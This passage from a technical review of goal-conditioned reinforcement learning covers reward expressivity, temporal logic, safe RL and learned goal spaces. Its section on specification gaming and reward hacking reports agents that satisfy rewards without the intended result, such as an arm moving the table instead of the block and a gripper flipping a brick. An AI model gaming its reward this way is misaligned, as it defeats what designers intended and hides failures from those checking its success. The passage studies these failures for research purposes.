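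It is debatable whether this is a fault in the goal or in the conditions. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the limit stands for something else, such as the cost of electricity, and that a reward that included this cost directly would satisfy independence. But some limits are real. If the robot's power supply can deliver only 20 watts on average, an owner has good reason to change preferences as in the example.

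Completeness is also contentious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals involving incomparable or incommensurable values. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designers may have no view on how many minutes of delay would justify a given risk of injury, which is different from finding the two equally bad, but any single reward commits them to an answer.

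Even for a goal that meets all five conditions, the theorem guarantees only that *some* reward function exists. A fixed goal space contains one function R(φ(s′), g) for each g, and the reward function the goal needs may not be among them. An ordinary Markov reward could protect the glass of water on the FetchPush table by penalizing the agent for knocking it over. The user of a trained FetchPush agent can't add that penalty, because they can choose only the three coordinates of a goal.

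### Adding memory

Researchers have proposed many ways to expand what a designer or user can specify. All of them require someone to choose a vocabulary of regions, events, objects or costs and connect it to what the agent can observe.

The most direct fix is to add history to the state. One extra bit that records the last cloth used makes the cleaning rule Markov, and a counter does the same for jumps. For goals about keeping or changing something, Colas and colleagues mention adding the difference between the current state and the initial state. Adding elapsed time can help with deadlines, and adding energy used can help with energy budgets.

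Remembering the full history is impractical. With four possible actions, an episode of 50 steps has 4⁵⁰ possible action sequences, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are reasonable to learn from. A designer therefore has to decide which parts of the past to store. If the designer stores only jump counts, a goal can't later refer to the ball that used to be to the left of the sofa. Colas and colleagues suggest reward functions with a learned memory instead, though they found little research on them.

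A *reward machine* organises such memory using a finite set of machine states, a starting state, rules for moving between states, and a reward function for each move. For jumping twice, the machine states could be 0, 1, 2 and 3, the number of completed jumps, with 3 meaning three or more. Each time the robot lands, the machine moves up by one. The move from 1 to 2 earns a reward of 1, and the move from 2 to 3 earns −1 to discourage a third jump. If the agent receives the machine state as an additional input, it can jump from a given posture in state 1 and stand still in the same posture in state 2. The designer has to write the machine and a test for "landing", and a different time-extended request needs a different machine.

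### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* describes a whole trajectory with a formula. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for *next* (○), *always* (□), *eventually* (◇) and *until*. The request to avoid the paint becomes:

◇ target ∧ □ ¬paint

This formula means that the robot eventually reaches the target and is never in the paint. It is false for the 5-step path and true for the 8-step path, and no penalty has to be chosen. Jumping at least twice can be written as ◇(landing ∧ ○◇ landing), which means that the robot lands at some point and lands again later.

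But a formula is either true or false, so it can't express "as fast as possible." An 800-step route would satisfy the paint formula as well as the 8-step one. Linear temporal logic also describes only what actually happens. Skalse and Abate note that expressing "able to return" requires a logic that can describe possible futures, such as computation tree logic. The words "target" and "paint" still need tests, such as a distance check.

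Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Five of the 17 can each express something that the other four can't:

| Method | What determines a policy's score | Strength or weakness |
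|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards, with rules that change as events occur | A tiny change in the policy can only change the score by a tiny amount |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | Can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic world |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over an endless trajectory | Ignores differences that occur only at the start |
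| Function of the expected return | An ordinary return, passed through a function such as a threshold | Can express "succeed at least half the time, and more is no better" |
| Regularised reward | Ordinary rewards plus a term for how the policy distributes its choices | Can take the randomness of the policy itself into account |

A reward machine with discounted rewards does not exactly capture a goal such as "get there eventually". Suppose a robot opens the door to its target with probability p at each step. The robot is certain to get there eventually if p is above 0, but never does if p is 0. Linear temporal logic can capture this jump in the probability of success from 0 to 1. The discounted value instead rises smoothly with p, because arriving later counts for less.

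Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 methods they compared for specifying objectives is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. One of the more powerful methods may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which may be impractical. They considered only finite worlds and policies without memory, and didn't measure how hard it is to train an agent with each method. A designer can use their results to rule out methods that are unsuitable for a task, but not to predict which of the suitable ones will work in practice.

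### Combining goals and naming objects

A user can also build new goals by combining old ones with "and", "or" and "not". Colas and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Tasse and colleagues that lets an agent pursue such combinations immediately once it has learned a set of basic goals, but they say the method seems limited to goals that are target features. Combining goals about single states also doesn't produce goals about histories. A robot that walks through the paint to the target still satisfies "at the target and not in the paint" when it arrives. To rule out that route, the user would need the "always" operator from temporal logic.

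In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) describe states and goals as sets of *atoms*, which are simple facts about named objects. In a world of toy blocks, the goal {on(a, b), on(b, c)} describes a tower with a on top of b and b on top of c. The agent has reached the goal when both atoms are true, regardless of where the tower stands or where the other blocks are. A goal written as a set of coordinates would also fix the tower's location.

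This language also allows new forms of hindsight relabelling. Suppose the agent builds a different tower, with d on e and e on f. The researchers compared three ways to relabel such an episode:

1. The new goal is the complete final state, including every irrelevant fact.
2. The new goal is the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved. Here it achieved none, so there is nothing to learn from.
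3. The software replaces the names in the original goal, or in a connected part of it, with variables, which gives "some block X on Y, and Y on Z". It then looks for blocks that fit. It finds d, e and f, so the episode becomes a success for the goal {on(d, e), on(e, f)}.

The second and third methods learned general policies for large sparse-reward problems, some with billions of states. Both start with small parts of the goal and move on to larger parts as the agent improves.

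The method assumes that the agent sees the complete state and that every action has a predictable effect. The predicates come from a hand-written description of the domain, and the full set must be fixed before training. If the description contains "on" but not "upright", the user can ask for a tower of any blocks in any order, but can't require the blocks to be upright. The goals also describe only the final state, so the user can't forbid the agent from knocking over another tower on the way.

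### Separate rewards and costs

For some tasks, the best fix is to keep several rewards separate instead of combining them into one number. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the cleaning robot, one reward could count uses of the red cloth and another could count uses of the blue cloth. A policy is acceptable if both totals reach a minimum. This excludes the two policies that use the same cloth everywhere, without adding memory to the state.

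Safety researchers often keep the goal-reaching reward and add a cost with its own limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) uses the same kind of sparse reward as FetchPush, plus a separate function C(s) that is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its return while keeping the probability of a violation below a limit δ. If the paint counts as a violation and δ is 5%, the robot can't choose the 5-step path, because that path always violates the constraint. This is true however long the detour is, whereas a penalty would have to be larger for a longer detour.

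The agent needs examples to learn where the violations are. Quessy and colleagues gave it recordings of successful episodes and deliberate violations. In a simple task where the agent had to go around an obstacle, it needed at least 125 demonstrations with an earlier method and 25 with theirs, which discards recent episodes if the agent has been doing badly.

The way costs are combined over time also matters. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) defines a cost function h(s) that is positive only in states the agent must never enter. Many methods limit the expected sum of such costs, but then safe states can compensate for dangerous ones. For example, costs of −1, −1 and +1.5 add up to −0.5, which looks acceptable even though the agent must never enter the third state. The paper's method instead estimates the largest cost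 still to come, which in this example is 1.5.

One method first trains a safety policy in simulation, without any goals. A second policy then learns to reach target positions, and the safety policy takes over whenever the risk becomes too high. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated drone, this kept mistakes to a minimum while the agent learned to reach a substantial part of the goal space.

The safety policy doesn't depend on the goal because Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues regard safety as independent of what the agent is trying to do. That is reasonable for a drone that must never crash. But a user who wanted the drone to stay out of one room for an afternoon couldn't request this by choosing a goal. Someone would have to write a new cost function and retrain the safety policy.

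## When the goal is reached and the intention is not

When a goal space leaves out something that matters, an agent can reach its goal in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal point. They rewarded it for staying upright and for getting closer to the goal, but didn't penalise it for moving away. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of such cases, the program learned to ride in circles around the goal. Unless a circle is centred exactly on the goal, part of each lap brings the bicycle closer and earns a reward, while the rest brings no penalty. With a potential-based bonus, the penalty for moving away would have cancelled the reward for approaching.

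### Telling failures apart

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

The second objective is usually only in the designer's head. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) wrote it down for a set of small test worlds. Each world gives the agent a reward and also has a hidden *performance function* that measures the intended behaviour. If the two differ, the world tests for a specification problem, and if they are the same, any bad behaviour is a robustness problem.

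An agent can also fail because it never learns the task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm made no progress if both bricks started on the table. The reward described the task correctly, but random movements almost never stack two bricks.

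In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct and the agent is competent, but the agent has learned to pursue something that coincided with the reward only during training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

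In *AGI safety course workbook*, teaching material from Google DeepMind, Shah and Krakovna separate such cases by asking whether the training data (here including the rewards) was incorrect, and whether the agent acts competently towards some goal. For the bicycle, both answers are yes. For the CoinRun agent, only the second is yes. For Popov and colleagues' arm with the sparse reward, both are no.

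A simulator bug is an error in the physics, whether or not an agent exploits it. In Farama Foundation's *Pusher*, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, the object was less dense than air until version 5 corrected this. But an agent may exploit a bug, as when a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and Uesato's article also counts this as specification gaming, and treats the bug as a flaw in the task specification, because the designer wrongly assumed that the physics was sound.

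### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, which is the reward the agent receives. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, the proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

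Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. Suppose a careful FetchPush arm takes 25 steps to bring the block to its target, while a hasty one takes 20 steps and knocks over a glass of water. The returns are −25 and −20, so the hasty arm scores higher. If the designer considers a spilled glass as bad as 100 extra steps, the true returns are −25 and −120, so the FetchPush reward is hackable.

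Their main result is that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action in that state. A reward is thus like a compass direction in which a policy should move. If one person wants to go north and another wants to go north-east, a step to the west-north-west moves the first forward and the second back. There is always such a step unless both want to go in the same direction.

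By the proof about equal achieved goals, a goal-reaching reward scores two policies equally if they move the block identically, even if only one of them spills the water. A designer who cares about the water would rank one above the other, so the proxy and the designer's true reward rank policies differently. Neither reward is trivial, so the proxy must be hackable. The same holds for any goal mapping that omits something the designer cares about, as long as the agent can change it without changing the achieved goals. It also holds for every target, because the mapping omits the same thing for all of them.

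The theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies exists where switching from one to the other raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The pair can come from anywhere in the set of all possible policies, many of which no training run would produce, and the policy with the highest proxy return may still be a good one. The theorem also covers only Markov true rewards in environments with finitely many states. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some useful proxies differ from the true reward and are still unhackable.

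The danger therefore depends on how widely the agent searches. This is close to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Krakovna, Uesato and their co-authors similarly point out that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and reach something near the intended solution, while a stronger one finds the loophole. A reward that has worked well for years can fail when researchers improve the learning method.

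### The moving table

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case from FetchPush in which a robot arm trained with hindsight experience replay was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table, but achieved the goal by moving the table. The list credits the case to an issue that Chopra reported in 2018 for FetchPush-v0, the first version of the task. The account is one sentence about a single policy, with no success rate and no explanation of how the arm got hold of the table. It is best treated as an anecdote, but the reward makes it easy to see why such a policy would score well.

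Plappert and colleagues mention the table in their task description, but the reward calculation doesn't include it. According to Farama's documentation of later versions, the block's position and the target are both in global coordinates, which don't move with the table. If the block is 10 centimetres short of the target and the arm shifts the table by 10 centimetres with the block on top, the distance falls to zero and the reward is 0, just as if the arm had pushed the block. None of the 25 numbers the agent observes describes the table, so a designer who looked only at the agent's data wouldn't notice anything unusual.

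The feature that made this possible is the table's position. An obvious repair would be to measure the block's position relative to the table:

φ(s) = position of the block − position of the table

Moving the table with the block on it would then achieve nothing. But the arm could instead hold the block still and drag the table underneath it, which changes the block's position relative to the table just as a push would. The designer would have to exclude both tricks by including the table's position in the goal as well as the block's, or by fastening the table to the floor.

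Fastening the table is the sensible repair in a simulator, where the table may have been left movable by mistake. If so, the arm exploited a bug when it moved the table. On a physical robot with a light table, the same reward would have the same loophole without any bug. The designers' assumption that tables stay put would be wrong, and they could not detect the error from the reward.

### The flipped brick

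Popov and colleagues found a similar loophole when they gave their Lego-stacking arm intermediate rewards. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 when its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. They describe the 3-centimetre condition as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

While they were designing these rewards, the arm collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the software measured height from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and Uesato's article, that point was the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down.

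The article also gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the face. Krakovna later corrected this in a comment on *Specification gaming*, saying that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above the threshold. A reader had wondered why the arm didn't put the upturned brick on top of the other one to raise its bottom face even higher, but the extra height would have earned no more reward.

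The goal leaves out the brick's orientation. The article suggests a fuller specification, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. Each condition excludes a particular wrong result that the designer has to think of beforehand.

Further training could affect the two cases differently. With the published values, an arm that flips the brick and waits earns at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 in a 150-step episode, while arms that stacked reliably earned more than 100. Flipping was therefore a poor strategy even by the stated reward, and an arm that explored more might have abandoned it. In FetchPush, moving the table to the right place earns the maximum reward at every step from then on. If moving the table is as quick as pushing, further training would not discourage it.

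Popov and colleagues also saw arms that held the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others did not stack because they would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. After the researchers dealt with these problems, their trained arms stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. People can repair specification errors one at a time when they watch the arm, know what stacking looks like and can change the reward.

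### Arriving and then falling

A robot that reaches its target and immediately falls over also seems to have met its goal as specified. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that some agents trained with contrastive reinforcement learning reached the goal and then fell, overshot into a wall or collided with a moving obstacle. This method learns from the later states of each episode how likely an action is to lead to a goal. In their tasks, a failure such as a fall or a collision ends the episode.

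The cause lies in how the method picks those later states. For each recorded action, the software draws a random delay of h steps, with this probability:

q(h) = (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹

The state h steps after an action serves as an example of a goal that the action led to. But if the robot falls after 10 steps, the software can draw only from those 10 states. The agent learns which goals it reached before the fall but not how many further steps the fall prevented.

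Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the *survival mass*:

Z(s, a) = Σₕ q(h) · P(no failure up to step h)

This is the probability that a random delay ends before the robot fails. For an episode with L steps left before failure, it is 1 − γᴸ. With γ = 0.99, the probability is about 0.10 if the robot falls after 10 steps and almost exactly 1 if it stays upright for 1,000.

Suppose a robot can lunge at a nearby target or walk to it carefully. If it lunges, it is at the target from step 3 to step 10 and then falls. If it walks, it arrives at step 51 and stays until the episode ends at step 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the two actions compare as follows:

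| | Lunge | Careful walk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a state drawn from the episode is at the target | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Survival mass Z | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correct value (the product of the two) | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The uncorrected method uses only the first row, so it ranks the lunge higher. The correct value of the careful walk is about eight times as high.

Short episodes also get too much weight when the method combines several of them. If an action led to a fall after 10 steps in one episode and to 1,000 safe steps in another, the short episode should supply about 9% of the evidence about where the action leads, but the uncorrected method gives it half. Early in training, most episodes end in quick failures, so the agent learns mainly from those and may never get beyond them. Li and colleagues call this *catastrophic failure bootstrapping*.

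They make two corrections. The first multiplies each example's contribution to training by 1 − γᴸ for its episode, which reduces the share of the short episode from half to 9%. However, the resulting probabilities still add up to 1 for every action, however soon the robot falls. The second correction therefore changes the score by which the policy chooses actions:

corrected score = f(s, a, g) + log Z(s, a)

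Since f is a logarithm, adding log Z to it is the same as multiplying the quantity inside the logarithm by Z, as in the last row of the table. A small additional network estimates Z by learning from yes-or-no examples of whether the robot was still going after a randomly chosen delay.

### Results on twelve tasks

Li and colleagues tested the corrected method, Safe-CRL, on two navigation tasks and ten walking tasks. They made the ground slippery in the walking tasks and weakened the humanoid's motors, so that failures were common. Each cell below lists the uncorrected method's result first and Safe-CRL's second, both averaged over five training runs. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. "Ant" is a four-legged robot, and "pitfall" tasks contain areas that the robot must not enter.

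| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes in which the robot reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 81.6% → 83.0% |
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74.2% → 79.7% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87.2% → 81.0% |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58.3% → 54.0% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56.1% → 46.0% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62.4% → 51.8% |
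| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 72.9% → 62.7% |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 41.8% → 51.3% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 60.9% → 78.5% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 5.6% → 31.9% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 53.7% → 68.0% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 30.8% → 66.7% |

The corrected agents survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all twelve tasks. The gains in time at the goal were small in Ant H-Maze and in the first two tasks, where the goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it. The humanoid improved most. It learned to slow down between hazards, take detours and recover from near-falls.

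In five of the six Ant tasks, however, the corrected robot reached the goal in fewer episodes than the uncorrected one. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the job. A robot that has to hold a position should stay upright once it gets there, but a disposable probe only has to touch its target once. A benchmark that counted an episode as a success if the robot ever reached the goal would rank the uncorrected method higher on those five tasks.

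The second correction accounts for most of the improvement. In a smaller experiment on Humanoid Goal, time at the goal rose from 14 steps to 28 with the first correction alone, to 289 with the second alone and to 297 with both. Larger networks did not make up for the lack of corrections, since in the walking tasks Safe-CRL with 8 layers did at least as well as the uncorrected method with 64.

The robots fell because of an error in the learning method, although their behaviour resembles specification gaming. Li and colleagues prove that when the reward is given for each step spent at the goal, the correct value of an action already includes the survival mass. A robot that falls earns nothing afterwards, so this reward favours staying upright, but the agents misjudged how much reward their actions would bring. Someone who only watched a robot reach its target and collapse couldn't tell this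 error from a badly specified reward, and might waste time rewriting a reward that was already right.

The fix requires one more bit of information at each step, indicating whether the robot has failed. Li and colleagues point out that the simulator already provides this bit when it ends an episode, so nobody has to label any data. But a designer decided what ends an episode. In the mazes, an Ant fails if it falls, but not if it slams into a wall and stays on its feet. A designer could add wet paint or a broken glass to the list of failures, which would give the agent an incentive to avoid them. The method doesn't directly handle harms that don't end the episode, such as gradual wear on the motors.

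### Do more goals help?

Training on many goals could make a misspecified reward either more or less harmful. If an engineer writes a separate reward function for each of 100 objectives, a mistake in one function affects only that objective, whereas a mistake in a goal space's single goal mapping affects every goal. An arm that has learned to move the table can use this trick for any target within reach.

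Hindsight relabelling can spread such a trick. If the arm accidentally shoves the table and the block ends up 12 centimetres from where it began, relabelling creates a copy of the episode with the block's new position as the goal, so the copy counts as a success. Training on such copies teaches the arm to move blocks by shoving the table, even though the episode failed at its original goal.

Varied goals can rule out a shortcut that works for only some of them. Flipping a brick raises its bottom face by about the height of the brick. If Popov and colleagues had set a different target height in each episode, some well above that, the arm could have reached the higher targets only by lifting the brick. Variety also helps against goal misgeneralisation. When the CoinRun researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents became less likely to run past it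 in the test.

Training on many goals gives the agent an incentive to abandon a shortcut that fails for some of them. If the shortcut works for every goal, as moving the table does, adding more goals of the same kind doesn't help, because the goal mapping still ignores the table. A new kind of goal might help, such as one that includes the table's position.

These experiments don't measure the combined result of the two effects. The CoinRun reward was correct throughout, so that result concerns what an agent learns from a good reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues reported faster learning with many targets, but they measured success by the block's position, which counts a moved table as a success. Li and colleagues' corrections lengthened survival more when goals jumped to a new place than when they stayed put (13.8% versus 5.0% in Point Goal, and 18.3% versus 2.2% in Car Goal). This suggests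 that correcting for failure matters more when the agent still has goals ahead of it, but the task's specification was the same with and without the corrections.

A direct test would keep a known fault in the goal mapping and vary only the number of goals. Researchers could leave the FetchPush table loose, train some arms on one target, some on ten and some on the whole square, and record how far each arm moves the table. They would need to measure the table's position separately, since neither the reward nor the success rate would show it.

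## Agents that learn a goal space from experience

The FetchPush reward doesn't account for a moving table because the engineers who wrote its goal mapping expected the table to stay put. If an agent built its own goal space from what it observed, engineers might not have to foresee such cases. Colas and colleagues divide learning a goal space into four problems: how to describe a goal (representation), how to measure success (reward), which descriptions are valid goals (range) and which goal to practise next (selection). Existing methods learn some of these and rely on an engineer to specify the rest.

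### Goals from camera images

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, wanted a robot arm to practise from camera images alone, without any information about where the objects are. Their method, RIG, works like this:

1. The arm moves at random while a camera records images, 10,000 of them in most of the simulated tasks.
2. A *variational autoencoder* trains on these images. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution, the prior, so that a random draw from the prior usually decodes to a plausible image.
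3. At the start of each episode, the software draws a random code z_g from the prior as the goal.
4. The agent acts, and its reward is higher the closer the code of the current image is to the goal: r = −‖z − z_g‖.
5. For training, the software relabels recorded steps. Half of the new goals are fresh draws from the prior, and the other half are codes of images from later in the same episode.
6. From time to time, the autoencoder trains on the new images as well.

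If the current image has the code (0.2, 1.0) and the goal is (0.5, 0.6), the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the reward is −0.5. After training, a user can give the robot a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns the photograph into a code.

On a physical arm that had to push a puck, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target over 15 test runs, compared with 14.9 centimetres for hindsight experience replay. Hindsight experience replay measured success by the difference between pixels, so this experiment shows only that codes are a better basis for a reward than raw pixels. In simulation, RIG came close to the results of an agent that Nair and colleagues trained with exact positions. With two pucks RIG did better than that agent, probably because the reward based on positions could get the agent stuck in poor solutions. A RIG agent trained with two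 pucks also worked in tests with one or none, whereas a list of coordinates would have had entries for missing pucks.

A photograph of the FetchPush scene would show the table and the glass of water as well as the block, so an image goal can include things that coordinates leave out. But the encoder may give them little weight. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a puck covers 100 of them. Moving the puck changes about 200 pixels, perhaps by 0.5 each, so a reconstruction that leaves out the move has a squared error of 200 × 0.5² = 50. If a cloud dims the whole image by 0.1, a reconstruction that leaves out the dimming has a squared error of 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. A code too short to record both changes would reduce the error more by recording the light. RIG's autoencoder uses a different measure of error, but it also adds up over all pixels. An engineer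 can check for this problem by changing one thing at a time in the scene and measuring how far the code moves.

RIG can also set goals that the robot cannot reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that drawing goals from the prior assumes that the robot can reach every recorded state at any time. An arm that practised with a red puck yesterday may draw a goal with a red puck today, when only a blue one is on the table.

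### Which goals to practise

RIG's goals resemble what the camera has mostly recorded. If a door is closed in nearly all the images, it is closed in nearly all the goals, and the robot seldom practises opening it. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, correct this by giving each recorded state s a weight:

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0

Here q(s) is the current model's estimate of how common the state is. Suppose the door is closed in 90 of 100 images and open in 10. With α = −1, a closed-door image has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and an open-door image has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Each group then has a total weight of 100, so half of the new goals show an open door. With α = −0.5 the share is a quarter, and with α = 0 it stays at a tenth. The software trains a new model on the weighted images, draws goals from it, collects the states the agent reaches, and repeats.

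The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the states S that the agent reaches and its goals G:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

H(G) is the entropy of the goals, which is high if they are varied, and the weights increase it. H(G | S) is low if the final state leaves little doubt about which goal the agent was pursuing, and the reward, log q(G | S), trains the policy to reduce it. In the image tasks, Skew-Fit computes this reward with RIG's autoencoder, so the reward again favours states whose codes are close to the goal's.

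Pong and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the agent's goals spread evenly over all valid states, even if nobody knows beforehand which states are valid. One condition is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals. A policy that ignored its goals and stayed in one place would violate this condition.

They then let a physical arm practise with a door, using only camera images. With RIG alone, the arm had only begun to open the door after five hours. With Skew-Fit, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. They trained only one agent with each method, so luck may explain part of the gap, but Skew-Fit also did better in simulated tasks with six runs per method. In one simulated task, where an arm could pick up a ball, the arm lifted it at a nearly constant rate throughout training with most other methods.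 With Skew-Fit, it lifted the ball more and more often, because a few early lifts made a raised ball a common goal.

The agent had to make those early lifts without a goal that required them. Colas and colleagues regard this as a serious limit on exploration, because agents that take their goals from past states can select only goals within the *convex hull* of those states, roughly the region between them. A random code might represent a puck position between two recorded ones, but it is unlikely to represent a ball in the air if no recorded image showed one. Small accidents can still extend the region, and Skew-Fit makes better use of them than uniform sampling does. In a test with four connected rooms, goals drawn uniformly from past experience stayed mostly near the starting point, while Skew-Fit's goals spread over all four rooms. Agents that express goals in words can go further by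 combining familiar words into new goals.

Rarity is also a poor guide to what an agent can learn. Some methods that Colas and colleagues review use *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate. One of them gives each goal the value

v = (1 − success rate) × learning progress

If success at a goal has risen from 20% to 40%, the goal's value is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If success has stayed at 50% because the floor is slippery, the value is 0. A measure like this might have steered Åström and colleagues' agents away from the unreliable squares on Frozen Lake. Because the measure uses the absolute value of the change, it also leads an agent back to goals it has begun to forget.

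### Learning the reward as well

In RIG, an engineer still decides that success means a small distance between codes. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, argue that visual similarity is unlikely to work in complex scenes, where objects vary in appearance and much of the view has nothing to do with the goal. Their method, DISCERN, learns its own measure of similarity:

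1. The software keeps a collection of past images and picks one at random as the goal.
2. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps.
3. A network turns the final image, the goal and K decoys (other images from the collection) into vectors. It computes the cosine similarity ℓ between the final image and each candidate, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
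4. From these similarities, the network guesses which candidate was the goal. Training makes the correct guess more likely.
5. The agent's reward is max(0, ℓ_g) at the last step, where ℓ_g is the similarity to the goal, and 0 at every earlier step.

The probability that the network assigns to the true goal is:

exp(βℓ_g) / [exp(βℓ_g) + Σₖ exp(βℓₖ)], with β = K + 1

With three decoys, for example, β is 4. If the final image has a similarity of 0.8 to the goal and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 to the decoys, the true goal gets a probability of about 85%, and the agent's reward is 0.8.

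This training encourages the network to ignore whatever the agent can't influence. In the video game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. The submarine's final position helps identify the goal, but the fish move independently of the goal. DISCERN learned to match the submarine's position and disregard the fish. It reached a large share of the test goals in Seaquest and in another game, Montezuma's Revenge. None of three other rewards, including pixel distance and autoencoder-based similarity, led to reliable success in either game.

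DISCERN had mixed results on simulated control tasks. In one with a pole balanced on a cart, it learned to match the goal's cart position but not its pole angle. Warde-Farley and colleagues note that gravity makes most of the goal states unstable. The guessing task may add to the problem. As long as the pole falls the same way whatever the goal, its angle doesn't help the network guess the goal, so training does little to make the similarity depend on it. The agent then gets little reward for learning to control the angle.

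Contrastive reinforcement learning also trains a network to tell true outcomes from decoys, but a person often chooses the distribution of training goals.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, do without goal images. Their method, DIAYN, starts with a list of numbered *skills* that have no meaning at first. In each episode the software draws a skill z, with equal probability p(z) for all of them, and the policy acts with z as an input. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each state s which skill is in use. The reward is:

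r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With 10 skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. If it gives the correct skill a probability of 0.1, which is no better than chance, the reward is 0. The policy also earns a bonus for acting randomly. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly close to another would be hard to recognise.

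In this way, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at different speeds and to do flips. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. But a user can't request a result directly, and has to find out what each skill does or score the skills with a reward function.

The formula doesn't require the skills to be useful either. With 10 skills, the reward for each step can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3. An arm could reach that by holding its gripper over 10 different parts of the table, and moving the block wouldn't increase the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues studied running, jumping and balancing rather than the handling of objects, so their results don't show how often this happens. Their remedy is to let the discriminator use only features a designer has selected. In a navigation task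 for the four-legged robot, they restricted the discriminator to the robot's centre of mass, and performance improved. For a block, a designer could restrict it to the block's coordinates, which would bring back FetchPush's goal mapping.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023) found that DIAYN learned more slowly as the number of skills grew, and concluded that many separate skills can't replace a continuous range of them. Letting the agent learn more of the four parts doesn't always help either. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to select each skill. It soon practised only a handful, because it selected the more distinctive skills more often and the others couldn't improve. DIAYN avoids this by fixing how often each skill is selected.

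### Starting with too many goals

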